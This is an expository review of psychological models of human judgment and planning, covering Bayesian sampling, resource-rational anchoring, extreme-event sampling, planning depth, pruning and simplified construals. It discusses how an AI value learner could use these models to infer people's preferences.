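The University of Warwick psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argue that the brain does not represent probabilities at all, but draws samples instead. In *Bayesian Brains Without Probabilities*, a talk that shares its title with their 2016 paper, Sanborn (2025) notes that models that treat people as ideal statisticians explain perception, movement and language, yet people give badly wrong answers to simple questions about probability. Exact calculation is also impractical, since six variables can have more than 3 million possible causal structures. A brain that draws samples never has to list these possibilities. Its answers would obey the laws of probability if it drew infinitely many samples, but with only a few they go wrong in predictable ways.

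Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, worked out how such a brain should turn samples into a stated probability. The obvious method is to report the proportion of samples in which the event happens. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and sees it hit would then have to say that she is certain to hit it. The Bayesian sampler tempers the proportion with a prior belief about what probabilities are usually like:

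estimate = (S + b) / (k + 2b)

S is the number of samples in which the event happens, and b is the strength of the prior (Zhu and colleagues write β for b and N for k). With b = 1, if the event happens in the only sample drawn, the estimate is two thirds. On average, the formula pulls estimates towards 50%, and people's judgments avoid the extremes in the same way. With five samples and b = 1, the average estimate is 18% for an event with a probability of 5%, and 82% for one with a probability of 95%.

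The formula also explains why people's probability estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If an event has a probability of 30% and is divided into three equally likely parts, then with five samples and b = 1 the average estimate is 36% for the whole event and 21% for each part, so the parts add up to 64%. Participants in experiments show this excess, and it grows with the number of parts. The conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, follows if two events take longer to imagine than one and people therefore draw fewer samples. If A has a probability of 10% and gets ten samples, its average estimate is 17%, while if "A and B" has a probability of 8% and gets four samples, its average estimate is 22%.

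A rival model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts assumes that people report plain proportions but misread each remembered instance with a fixed probability d. When d = b / (k + 2b), it predicts the same average judgment of any single event as the Bayesian sampler, but the two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability of frost given that it is icy. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked 59 students for the probabilities of English weather being icy, frosty, normal or typical, alone and in combination, and used the answers to form sums that should average zero under the rival model. Seven of the eight sums differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best fit the average judgments of 40 participants, compared with 18 for the rival model.

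In a second experiment, with 84 students and weather events that were less closely related, the sums no longer separated the models, though the Bayesian sampler still fitted the averages better for 52 of the students. When Zhu and colleagues fitted every answer instead of the averages, the Bayesian sampler did better only if they limited it to about 17 samples or fewer. When they allowed it 24 or more, the rival model fitted more people in the second experiment.

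*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to this model that drops the assumption that samples are independent. Drawing independent samples requires knowing the probability of every hypothesis, which is the calculation that sampling was meant to avoid. The new model moves from one hypothesis to a nearby one and only needs to compare their probabilities. Each sample therefore resembles the last, and the starting point affects the answer. This explains why people give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", and a lower one if the example is an untypical shampoo bottle. Each sample also takes time, so the model predicts response times and confidence as well as choices. Zhu and colleagues mostly test whether it reproduces the direction of known effects, and leave precise fits to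 models of particular tasks.

### How sampling differs from the logit rule

Sampling and the logit rule agree exactly in one case. Suppose a person keeps imagining outcomes until one option leads by T samples. If A is better than B with probability p, the odds that she chooses A are

(p / (1 − p))^T

This is a logit rule in which beta equals T and the value of each option is the logarithm of its probability of being best. Drawing one sample corresponds to T = 1. The usual logit rule instead uses an option's expected payoff as its value. With a payoff of 1 for a right choice, the two options' expected payoffs differ by 2p − 1, and a beta of 2.1 reproduces the choices of a one-sample person almost exactly when p is 0.6 or 0.7. At p = 0.9, she chooses the option more likely to be better 84% of the time under the logit rule and 90% under the sampling model. When A is certain to be better, she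 still chooses B 11% of the time under the logit rule, but never under the sampling model.

An experimenter can therefore tell the two models apart by offering an option that is better in every possible state. People's attention sometimes slips, so a fair comparison would give both models a small fixed rate of random errors. Doubling all the payoffs also helps distinguish the models. Under the logit rule with a fixed beta, choices become more accurate, while a person with a fixed k chooses exactly as before, because doubling never changes which option does best on her samples. This second test is weaker if people draw more samples when the stakes rise, as the 25 studies suggest they do.

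Response times provide further evidence, since the plain logit rule makes no prediction about them. Someone who samples until one option leads by two draws needs four samples on average when the options are evenly matched, and 2.4 when one of them is better with probability 0.9, so she should take longer over close decisions. Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Think again?*, tested this by asking people whether a ball bouncing in a box would go through a hole. They varied the size of the hole and the margin by which the ball went through, and concluded that people run more mental simulations when the outcome is more uncertain.

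### Objections to the sampling account

Probability matching has several other explanations. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses the possibility that people are searching for patterns. Truly random sequences are rare outside the laboratory, and people who match when there is no pattern do better than others when there is one. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching to people trying out the worse option and giving too much weight to the latest outcomes. Three experiments in *Banking on a Bad Bet* link matching to a habit of forming expectations about the whole sequence, such as seven greens and three blues in the next ten trials.

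All three explanations depend on a series of trials, so they do not account for the cake predictions, where people judged different events and had no sequence to learn. But they weaken the evidence that people draw more samples when more is at stake, because that evidence comes entirely from matching experiments. With larger prizes, people may just stop looking for patterns.

The other main objection is that nobody observes the samples. Researchers infer k from how much people's answers vary, and some of that variation could come from faulty memory or careless responding. Even if the Bayesian sampler is correct, average judgments cannot determine k, because four samples with b = 1 give the same average for every event as one sample with b = 0.25. Repeated answers vary less with four samples. For an event with a probability of 50%, their standard deviation is 17 percentage points with four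 samples and 33 with one. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project describes a method by Sundh and colleagues that uses this variation, and reports that people's judgments fit a small number of samples adjusted by a prior.

Researchers can also ask people to produce samples aloud. *Explaining the flaws in human random generation* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people generated random sequences. A general model of mental sampling explained the sequences better than models built for that task. The sequences also had momentum, meaning that people tended to keep moving in the same direction. This supports the autocorrelated sampler and suggests that the independent samples in *One and Done?* are a simplification. It is uncertain whether people use the outcomes they say aloud when they choose silently.

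### Using the number of samples to infer values

In a value learner's model of a person, k replaces beta. The probability that the person chooses an action is the probability that the action has the highest total payoff over k samples. The learner can estimate this probability for each candidate reward function by simulating many sets of k samples. If k is unknown, the learner infers it together with the rewards.

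In an invented example, a tourist can save 1 unit by skipping travel insurance, but one trip in twenty ends in a loss she values at 30 units. Skipping insurance therefore has an expected value of −0.5 relative to buying it. She imagines five trips and buys insurance if at least one goes wrong. All five go well 77% of the time, so she skips insurance that often. An observer who uses the logit rule with a beta of 2 would expect someone with her values to skip it 27% of the time. To explain 77%, the observer has to conclude that she values the loss at only about 8 units, and an assistant with this belief would take risks for her that she would not want.

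An observer who knows that she draws five samples avoids this error, but cannot yet tell how much the loss matters to her, because at the current price she would skip insurance on 77% of trips for any loss above 5 units. The observer can find out by raising the price. Once it passes 6 units, one bad trip in five samples no longer justifies buying, and she skips insurance on 98% of trips. The loss is five times the price at which this jump occurs, or 30 units.

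The calculation requires the observer to know her beliefs. If she thought that one trip in a hundred went wrong, she would skip insurance 77% of the time with about 26 samples, and the observer would infer a much larger loss from the jump. The observer should ask her how likely the loss is, though her answer will also come from a few samples, or use response times as separate evidence about k. The number of samples may also differ between people. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that people whose probability judgments about poker hands were more consistent were also more accurate, as would be expected if they drew more samples.

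One person's repeated choices may not come from independent samples. Vul and colleagues asked people to guess the price of the same product several times, and each person's guesses varied much less than prices in the shops. One explanation is that people remember their earlier samples and reuse them. If the tourist imagines five trips once and relies on them all year, her ten uninsured trips reflect only one deliberation. A learner that treated them as ten separate deliberations would become far too confident about both her values and k.

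Most of the evidence for sampling concerns people's judgments of what is likely, but value learners need sampling to describe preferences. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the autocorrelated sampler to preferences, predicting choices, response times, confidence and valuations from one process. Its predictions closely matched people's choices but were less accurate than those of the leading models of such tasks, which predict fewer kinds of response.

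## Explaining cognitive biases as savings in thinking

Psychologists have described dozens of systematic errors in human judgment. An observer who models each error separately to infer a person's values will have little guidance in situations that nobody has studied. Lieder and Griffiths point out that psychologists have proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. They propose deriving the shortcuts from people's goals and the time and effort that thinking takes, an approach they call resource-rational analysis.

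### From a task to a mental strategy

Lieder's summary sets out the procedure in five steps. First, the modeller describes the problem the mind has to solve, such as guessing a number, and its ideal solution. Second, she proposes a class of algorithms the mind might use, and specifies the mental resources they require and the benefit of a more accurate answer. Third, she finds the algorithm that best balances accuracy against resources. Fourth, she compares its predictions with people's behaviour. Fifth, if the two differ substantially, she revises her account of the problem or of the mind's limits and starts again.

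Vul and colleagues' analysis of sampling has the same structure. The algorithms differ in how many samples they draw, and the resource they use is time.

Lieder and Griffiths assume both that people have limited cognitive resources and that they use them well, because infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. Assuming good use rules out most of the mechanisms that fit within the limits.

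### Stopping short of the right answer

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from such a number, called the anchor, and adjust it, but stop too soon.

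Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested a model in which stopping early makes sense. The person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. She always accepts a change that makes her estimate more plausible, given what she knows. If a change makes it less plausible, she accepts it with a probability equal to the new plausibility divided by the old. After very many steps, the starting point no longer matters, and her estimate is a random draw from her beliefs. But each step takes time, so she takes the number of steps with the lowest total cost:

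t* = argmin { E|x − x̂_t| + γt }, over all numbers of steps t

Here x is the true value, x̂_t is her estimate after t steps, and γ is the penalty for each step in units of error. She does not know x, so she cannot check how wrong her estimate is. The best she can do is take the number of steps that works best on average.

Suppose the anchor is typically 20 minutes from the right answer and each step removes a tenth of the remaining error. The first steps then help most, with the first removing 2 minutes of error and the fourteenth about 0.5. If the effort of a step is as bad for her as half a minute of error, she stops after 14 steps, with 4.6 minutes of error left. If the effort is twice as bad, she stops after 7, with 9.6 minutes left. If the penalty for errors also doubles, she takes 14 steps again. Those 14 steps leave 23% of the original distance from any anchor, so her bias grows in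 proportion to that distance.

To test these predictions, Lieder and colleagues asked people online to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Participants saw the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures, and could take as long as they liked. Each prediction earned up to 100 points. In some blocks people lost 30 points for each second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error. Twenty-four people were given no anchor, and Lieder and colleagues estimated their starting point from their answers. Another 43 first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a time the experimenters supplied. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time, as a percentage of the distance between the two.

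| Cost of time | Cost of errors | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | 10 points per unit | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| 30 points per second | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| 30 points per second | 10 points per unit | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted less when time costs were high and more when error costs were high, as the model predicts. They also predicted longer delays when given a late anchor (12.1 minutes on average) than when given an early one (10.0 minutes).

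The percentages exaggerate the bias. The experimenters drew each departure time at random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have been closer to the average than the actual times were. The differences between conditions are better evidence, because a perfect forecaster would have made the same predictions whether or not slower answers lost points. Lieder and colleagues used only two levels of each penalty, so people may simply have switched between a fast and a slow way of answering.

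In the third row of the table, taking time lost people many points and errors lost them none, so they would have earned the most by clicking at once. They still moved a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the right answer. They seem to have valued being right as well as earning points, like the participants who worked for a fraction of a cent in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### Whether more time reduces anchoring

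Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found that estimates made after high and low anchors differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. It is much less clear whether the effect shrinks when people think harder. The meta-analysis found smaller effects when people had incentives. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, anchoring was stronger when people had to do another mental task at the same time, but incentives made little or no difference. Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 people in total, in which neither mental load nor a warning about the bias changed the strength of anchoring.

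The most direct challenge comes from *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), which reports four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the largest, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run, after seeing a high or low anchor, an answer that supposedly came from another participant. A seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but the anchors had as much influence as they did without it. In another study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Their estimates were 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, and a time limit that halved response times did not significantly change this gap. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

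A defender of the resource-rational model can reply that nobody in these studies earned anything for accuracy, so participants may have made few adjustments even without a deadline. The model also predicts that extra adjustment steps hardly help when people know very little, because a change in either direction then seems about equally plausible. For some hard questions with supplied anchors, its predicted adjustment was 44% of the distance with either five steps or nine. Both replies are consistent with the model, but they also mean that almost any result of these studies would have been compatible with it. Röseler and colleagues doubt that the biases in the bus task are anchoring, because the task is so unlike the usual ones.

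Supplied anchors may also work partly as information. Someone asked about a particular number may reasonably assume that the questioner thinks it plausible. The meta-analysis found weaker effects, or none, for random numbers, which fits this explanation. If so, an observer should treat the anchor's influence as a change in the person's beliefs rather than correct for it as if she had stopped thinking too early.

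### Imagining the extremes first

A second bias concerns rare events with large consequences, such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. People overestimate how often they happen and give them too much weight in decisions. A person who decides by imagining a few typical outcomes would make the opposite mistake, since a few samples usually miss a rare disaster. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, which Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu published in 2018, explains the overweighting as a good way to use a small number of samples. The best sampler imagines outcome o with probability

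q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) is its utility and ū is the average utility of the person's past experiences. An outcome twice as far from the average comes to mind twice as often as its probability warrants. The sampler then corrects for this by giving extreme outcomes less weight when it adds up the samples. With few samples the correction is incomplete, so some bias remains, but the estimate varies much less from one occasion to the next than it would with ordinary sampling.

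The tourist deciding whether to buy travel insurance shows the benefit. Skipping insurance saves her 1 unit on a good trip and leaves her 29 units worse off on the one trip in twenty that goes wrong, so buying is the better choice. If she imagines five trips, sampled at their real probabilities, she buys only 23% of the time. She would have to imagine fourteen trips to buy more often than not.

Now suppose she imagines trips in proportion to their probability times the amount at stake in the choice. Good trips get a weight of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and bad trips get 0.05 × 29 = 1.45, so she imagines a bad trip 60% of the time. To correct for this, she divides the stake in each imagined trip by itself, so every trip counts as one vote for or against insurance. She buys insurance 60% of the time with one sample and 69% of the time with five. For any odd number of samples, she chooses the better option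 more than half the time.

The model fits several kinds of data. Lieder reports that the more extreme people consider an event, the more they overestimate its frequency, as the formula predicts. He also says the model explains 12 other phenomena in memory, in learning, and in choices where people either read the odds or learn them by experience. But newspapers report extreme events more often than ordinary ones, which could also explain the frequency data. In the experiment by Li, Falbén and colleagues, utility did not influence which outcomes people imagined, which contradicts the model's central assumption.

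If the model is right, an observer can use the bias to learn about a person's values. Suppose the tourist buys insurance 69% of the time. An observer who assumes that she imagines five trips, drawn with the probabilities she believes in, would have to conclude that she thinks one trip in five goes wrong. An observer who uses the extremity model can explain her choices with the true odds and infer from those choices how bad a loss would be for her. Under this model, with five samples, she would buy insurance 19% of the time if the loss were worth 10 units to her and 90% of the time if it were worth 60.

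### Shortcuts for choosing among gambles

In both examples the modeller proposed one type of algorithm and worked out how long it should run. A more ambitious approach is to search for the strategy itself. The modeller treats thinking as a Markov decision process. The state is what the person currently knows, and the actions are steps of thinking, such as looking up one payoff, each of which carries a penalty. Stopping yields the expected payoff of the option that looks best then. A learning algorithm can then find a good policy for thinking, just as it would for a maze.

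Lieder and colleagues tried this on a choice among several bets whose payoffs people had to uncover one at a time. In one version, each look cost the equivalent of 1 cent, the highest payoff was 25 cents, and one outcome was much more likely than the others. The algorithm found a shortcut that nobody had described before, which is to check only each bet's payoff for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. This combines Simon's rule of accepting what is good enough with the known shortcut of considering only the most important attribute. People used the new shortcut very often in the environments where it was the best strategy. The method also correctly predicted the most common strategy in each of four environments.

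Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to many more environments, with an experiment ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. They again found both familiar and new shortcuts with this method. People adapted their strategies to the environment and generally used their limited resources well, but they tended to collect too little information and did not always fully exploit the structure of the problem. The work has since appeared as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024).

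People tend to search too little. An observer who assumes that they search optimally, and infers from their behaviour how burdensome they find searching, will overestimate that burden. The observer may then think that people who stop early value their time more than they do.

### One model or a list of biases

A value learner needs to know how large a bias will be in situations where nobody has measured it. Suppose a guitar is worth $500 to a shopper, but its price tag says $900. She starts from $900 and adjusts 40% of the way to $500, so she offers $740. An observer who knows the tag price and the 40% figure can work backwards from her offer to $500. The next week she is in a hurry, adjusts only 20% of the way for a similar guitar, and offers $820. If the observer's list of biases still gives 40% for anchoring, he will infer that the second guitar is worth $700 to her. A model that links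 adjustment to time pressure would let him predict the smaller adjustment and infer $500 again.

A single model with a few costs also makes it harder to explain away choices as errors. An observer with a separate adjustable parameter for each bias can do this for almost any choice, and so learns little about the reward function from the data. If the same cost of time has to explain the shopper's offers, how many outcomes she imagines before buying insurance and how many bets she looks at, each kind of behaviour limits what the observer can assume about the others.

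That advantage depends on the costs being stable, and there is little evidence of that so far. In simulations of earlier anchoring experiments, the best-fitting number of adjustments ranged from 5 to 1,000. Some of this variation comes from different incentives, and some arises because a few large steps can produce the same adjustment as many small ones. The observer would have to estimate the cost again in each new situation, losing much of the benefit of having one model.

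Estimating it for each individual is even harder. A meta-analysis by Röseler (2024) found that most tasks for measuring how susceptible a person is to anchoring have very low reliability, so someone who seems strongly biased on one occasion may not on the next.

A shared model can also spread a mistake. If time pressure does not strengthen anchoring, as the studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues suggest, an observer who assumed it did would overcorrect the hurried shopper's offer and apply the same wrong cost of time to every other judgment. If the observer used a list of separate biases instead, an error about anchoring would affect only anchoring. A cautious learner could start from the shared model and adjust each bias separately where there are enough data.

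### Objections and replies

Critics of resource-rational analysis worry that a modeller can make any behaviour look sensible by choosing the right costs. The anchoring simulations show that this is a real danger. In one experiment, some people had to remember eight letters while they made their estimates. To fit the results, the model needed a cost per step of 4.58% of the cost of an error for these people and 0.003% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1,500. Remembering letters should make thinking harder, but nothing in the theory implies a difference that large.

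The best reply is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour they are meant to explain. The bus experiments did this in part, by charging people for time and errors. The number of steps in the anchoring model was also estimated from questions where people supplied their own anchors, then used to predict answers to other questions. The model correctly predicted that payment would make no difference to those answers. Costs estimated in one setting and tested in another can be wrong, so they constrain the model.

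Another objection is that finding the best strategy can take more thought than the original problem. For example, someone who worked out the ideal number of adjustments before estimating when a bus leaves would take so long that they missed it. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution, development and learning do most of the search for good strategies in advance, and Lieder gives a specific account of the learning. A person uses simple features of the problem, such as how many items there are to sort, to predict how much reward each strategy will bring and how long it will take. She picks the strategy with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for time, and improves her predictions each time she uses one. Choosing then takes one quick calculation per strategy. In an experiment where people chose between ways of sorting a list, only this model, of those Lieder compared,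 could account for their choices.

This answer works best for decisions that people make often. A person sorts things and catches buses many times, but may choose a pension or a career only once or twice, and so gets little feedback about which way of thinking works. The assumption that people's strategies are well adapted is weakest for these rare decisions, which are often the ones where an assistant most needs to know what someone values.

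Some errors do not look like savings in thinking. One objection in the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* concerned belief polarisation. Evidence against a belief should weaken it at least slightly, but people sometimes hold a belief central to their identity more strongly after seeing such evidence. The classic case is a cult whose members expected the world to end on a certain date and saw the date pass. Limited thinking can explain why someone changes her mind too little, but it does not obviously explain why she would become more confident in the belief.

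Background beliefs can explain some of these cases. If a woman believes that journalists attack only politicians who threaten powerful interests, an attack on her favourite politician is evidence to her that he is honest. A modeller could also suppose that people get utility from the belief itself. But that adds a new term to the reward function, and an assistant using that function might protect a comforting falsehood because it inferred that the person wanted to keep it.

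In the last step of Lieder's procedure, the modeller may stop even if people still fall well short of the predictions, provided she has made reasonable attempts to model their limits accurately. The remaining gap then counts as irrationality. A value learner can allow for such a gap by giving some probability to errors that limits on thinking don't explain. It then doesn't have to interpret a cult member's growing conviction as either an efficient shortcut or something the member wants.

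## Modelling how far ahead and in how much detail people plan

Judging a gamble or guessing a price takes one decision, but many choices matter mainly because of the choices that follow. A perfect planner would consider every possible sequence of choices, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With two options at each step, there are 256 sequences of eight steps.

Researchers describe planning as a search through a decision tree. The current situation is the root, and each action is a branch leading to a new situation with branches of its own. People can reduce the search by stopping at a certain depth and guessing the value of the rest, by dropping branches that look bad, by following the most promising branch first, or by simplifying the problem before they start. People overlook different consequences depending on which shortcut they use, so an observer who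 assumes the wrong shortcut may think a person does not care about something they never considered.

### Stopping at a fixed depth

A planner of depth k calculates exactly what will happen over the next k steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later:

Q(s, a, k) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + δ max_a′ Q(s′, a′, k − 1)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, R is the immediate reward, and δ is a discount factor that lowers the weight of later rewards. When k reaches 0, Q(s, a, 0) is the rough estimate, which could be zero or come from a rule of thumb or a habit.

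Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people use habit, a running average of the past rewards that followed the same action. They tested this with a three-stage game. On the first screen, people chose between two pictures, each of which led to its usual middle screen 70% of the time and to the other middle screen 30% of the time. On the middle screen they chose again, and their choice led to one of four final screens, again with a 70% chance of the usual one. Only one final screen held a point, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving.

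After someone wins a point, her next first choice shows how far ahead she looks. If she looks two steps ahead, she aims for the final screen where she won the point. If she got there by a rare transition from the middle screen, it is easier to reach through the other middle screen. If she looks one step ahead, she aims for the middle screen she was just on, because she now values it highly out of habit. If she acts purely on habit, she repeats her previous first choice.

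| Transitions in the rewarded round | Looks two steps ahead | Looks one step ahead, then uses habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Usual, then rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, then usual | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, then rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and fifteen others had 0.7 seconds. The choices of both groups fitted a mixture of looking two steps ahead and one step ahead, with no sign of pure habit on the first screen. The hurried group relied more on the one-step strategy. On the middle screen, where only one step remained, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. People who planned less on one screen also tended to plan less on the other.

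The estimate beyond the cut-off matters a great deal here because the middle screens never hold a point. A one-step planner who counted everything later as zero would have no reason to prefer either picture. An observer who modelled one-step planners this way would conclude that anyone with a clear preference must look two steps ahead, and would treat that person's one-step mistakes as noise.

### Dropping branches that look bad

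Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people stop thinking about a sequence of moves as soon as it includes a large loss. Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen, using two keys that led from each box to two others. Each move then won 140 or 20 pence, or lost 20 pence or a larger sum, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the group. The volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

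A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model stopped searching with some probability after each move, and with a different probability after a large loss. It also included a learned attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss.

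Pruning, the habit of not planning past a large loss, cost the 140-pence group nothing, because one of the best sequences always avoided the large loss. It cost the other two groups money, but they pruned about as often. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. A resource-rational model would be a poor choice for this task, because it would predict less pruning where pruning costs more.

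Pruning is easy to mistake for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a sequence loses 100 pence and then wins 140. Someone who stops at the loss values the sequence at −100, but so does someone who considers the whole sequence and minds losing 100 pence as much as she would enjoy winning 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models in which people could weigh each gain and loss differently. People weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, relative to their size, but adding pruning still improved the fit. Changing the gain that follows the loss can also distinguish the two explanations. If the gain rises to 300 pence, the person who dislikes losses values the sequence at 60 and takes it, while the person who prunes still values it at −100.

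### Following the most promising branch first

In a complex game, a player may look much further ahead along some branches than others. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) modelled this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a version of noughts and crosses in which the first player to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board wins. The game has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search exhaustively.

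Their model scores a position by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row, multiplying each count by a weight and adding a bonus for pieces near the centre. It then extends the best line of play found so far by scoring the possible next moves. It drops any move that scores much worse than the best one and updates the scores of earlier positions, assuming each player picks their best move. For example, if Black's two best moves score 2.3 and 1.8, the model first examines White's replies to the move scored 2.3. If one reply lowers that score to 0.3, the model turns to the other move. After each round, the search stops with a fixed probability. To allow for human error, the model adds noise to the scores and randomly overlooks some patterns.

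In games that 40 people played against each other, the model predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than picking free squares at random would. The fitted search trees also predicted, more loosely, how long people took (a correlation of 0.35) and, in a separate experiment with ten players, which squares they looked at (a correlation of 0.54).

Van Opheusden and colleagues define planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the search tree. In 30 people who played over five sessions, depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and better attention for 46. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth rose by about one move over 100 games. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time,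 they planned more deeply but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

Researchers know the reward function in such a game, because the players want to win. A value learner usually has to infer the reward function and must avoid confusing it with the evaluation function. A player's weight for three in a row reflects her belief about what leads to a win. An observer who treated that weight as a reward would conclude that she enjoys making rows of three, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might help her make one when she needed to block her opponent.

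The model is weak in that it stops planning at random, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their move. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) derive both when to stop and which branches to search from a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Their planner relies on habit beyond the branches it has searched, as in the three-screen game.

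### Adapting depth to the problem

If people use their effort well, they should look further ahead when a problem demands it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues tested this with phone puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025). Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the coloured dots on a grid without visiting any point twice, and they scored higher for finishing sooner. The analysis covered the 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

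Eluchans and colleagues built eight planners that looked between one and eight dots ahead. Each planner found the shortest path through that many dots, followed it and planned again. Always going to the nearest dot solves some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where a planner may need to look, say, five dots ahead. The researchers grouped the puzzles by the smallest depth that could solve them, then compared the number of dots people collected before first backtracking with results from 500 simulated runs of each planner.

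In every group, the planner with the smallest sufficient depth was most often the best fit. A model that used this depth for each puzzle also fitted better than any fixed-depth planner. The result held separately for puzzles worth normal points and those worth double.

However, people's choices varied more than these planners allowed. The fit improved greatly when the planners took a random step now and then, and they needed more randomness to fit choices on puzzles that required deeper planning. With this noise added, adaptive depth fitted no better than always looking eight dots ahead. People may therefore adapt their depth, or they may always try to look far ahead and make more slips on hard puzzles. The experiment also doesn't show how people would find the right depth. They might judge it at a glance, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works.

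People also preferred routes through well-connected points over the shortest routes, perhaps because such routes keep more options open. An observer who assumed that people always want the shortest path might infer that they like certain parts of the grid.

### Leaving details out of the problem

All the planners so far search a complete picture of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people simplify the picture first. Someone crossing a living room might keep the coffee table in mind and ignore the couch. The simplified problem is called a construal. In the model, a construal c is a set of causes and effects, such as "walking into the table stops me". The person works out the best plan for this simplified problem, π_c, and then carries it out in the real room. The value of the construal is

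V(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

U(π_c) is how well the plan does in the real problem, including any collision with the couch, and |c| is the number of items she keeps in mind. Each item therefore costs one unit of reward. The model assumes that people pick construals by a logit rule:

P(c) ∝ exp(V(c) / α)

The constant α has the same role as 1/β. Ho and colleagues set it to 0.1 before collecting data, so in their model people almost always pick the best construal.

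Suppose a maze has two routes to the goal, a corridor of 10 steps and a detour of 14, and each step costs one unit. Block X closes the corridor, and block Y stands in a corner away from both routes. If a person leaves out both blocks, she plans to use the corridor and keeps walking into X. The model slightly discounts later steps, so the value of this plan is about −100. If she keeps only X in mind, she takes the detour, and the construal is worth about −15, which is −14 for the steps and −1 for keeping one block in mind. If she keeps both, it is worth about −16. With α at 0.1, she is about 22,000 times as likely to keep only X as to keep both.

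In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included. Nearness to the route might explain this, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes with obstacles that affect the best plan but lie far from the best path. They asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. The model predicted how accurate and how confident people were.

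Simply looking at a maze or moving through it might also affect memory. In one control experiment, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but did a task that required no planning. In another, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an original participant's route. The model still predicted the planners' memories after allowing for what these control groups remembered. In another version of the experiment, people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. They looked more often and for longer at the obstacles that the model included.

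People might also notice some obstacles only because they come across them while searching for a path. Two standard search algorithms predict more attention to obstacles near the start and in tempting dead ends. Ho and colleagues compared these and eight other predictors with a version of their model that lets people change the construal as they plan. On all nine measures, removing the construal model worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

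The experiments do not show how people find a good construal. The researchers' program planned with every possible subset of obstacles, or 128 subsets in a maze with seven obstacles. This takes far more work than solving the maze once, and the researchers do not suggest that people do it.

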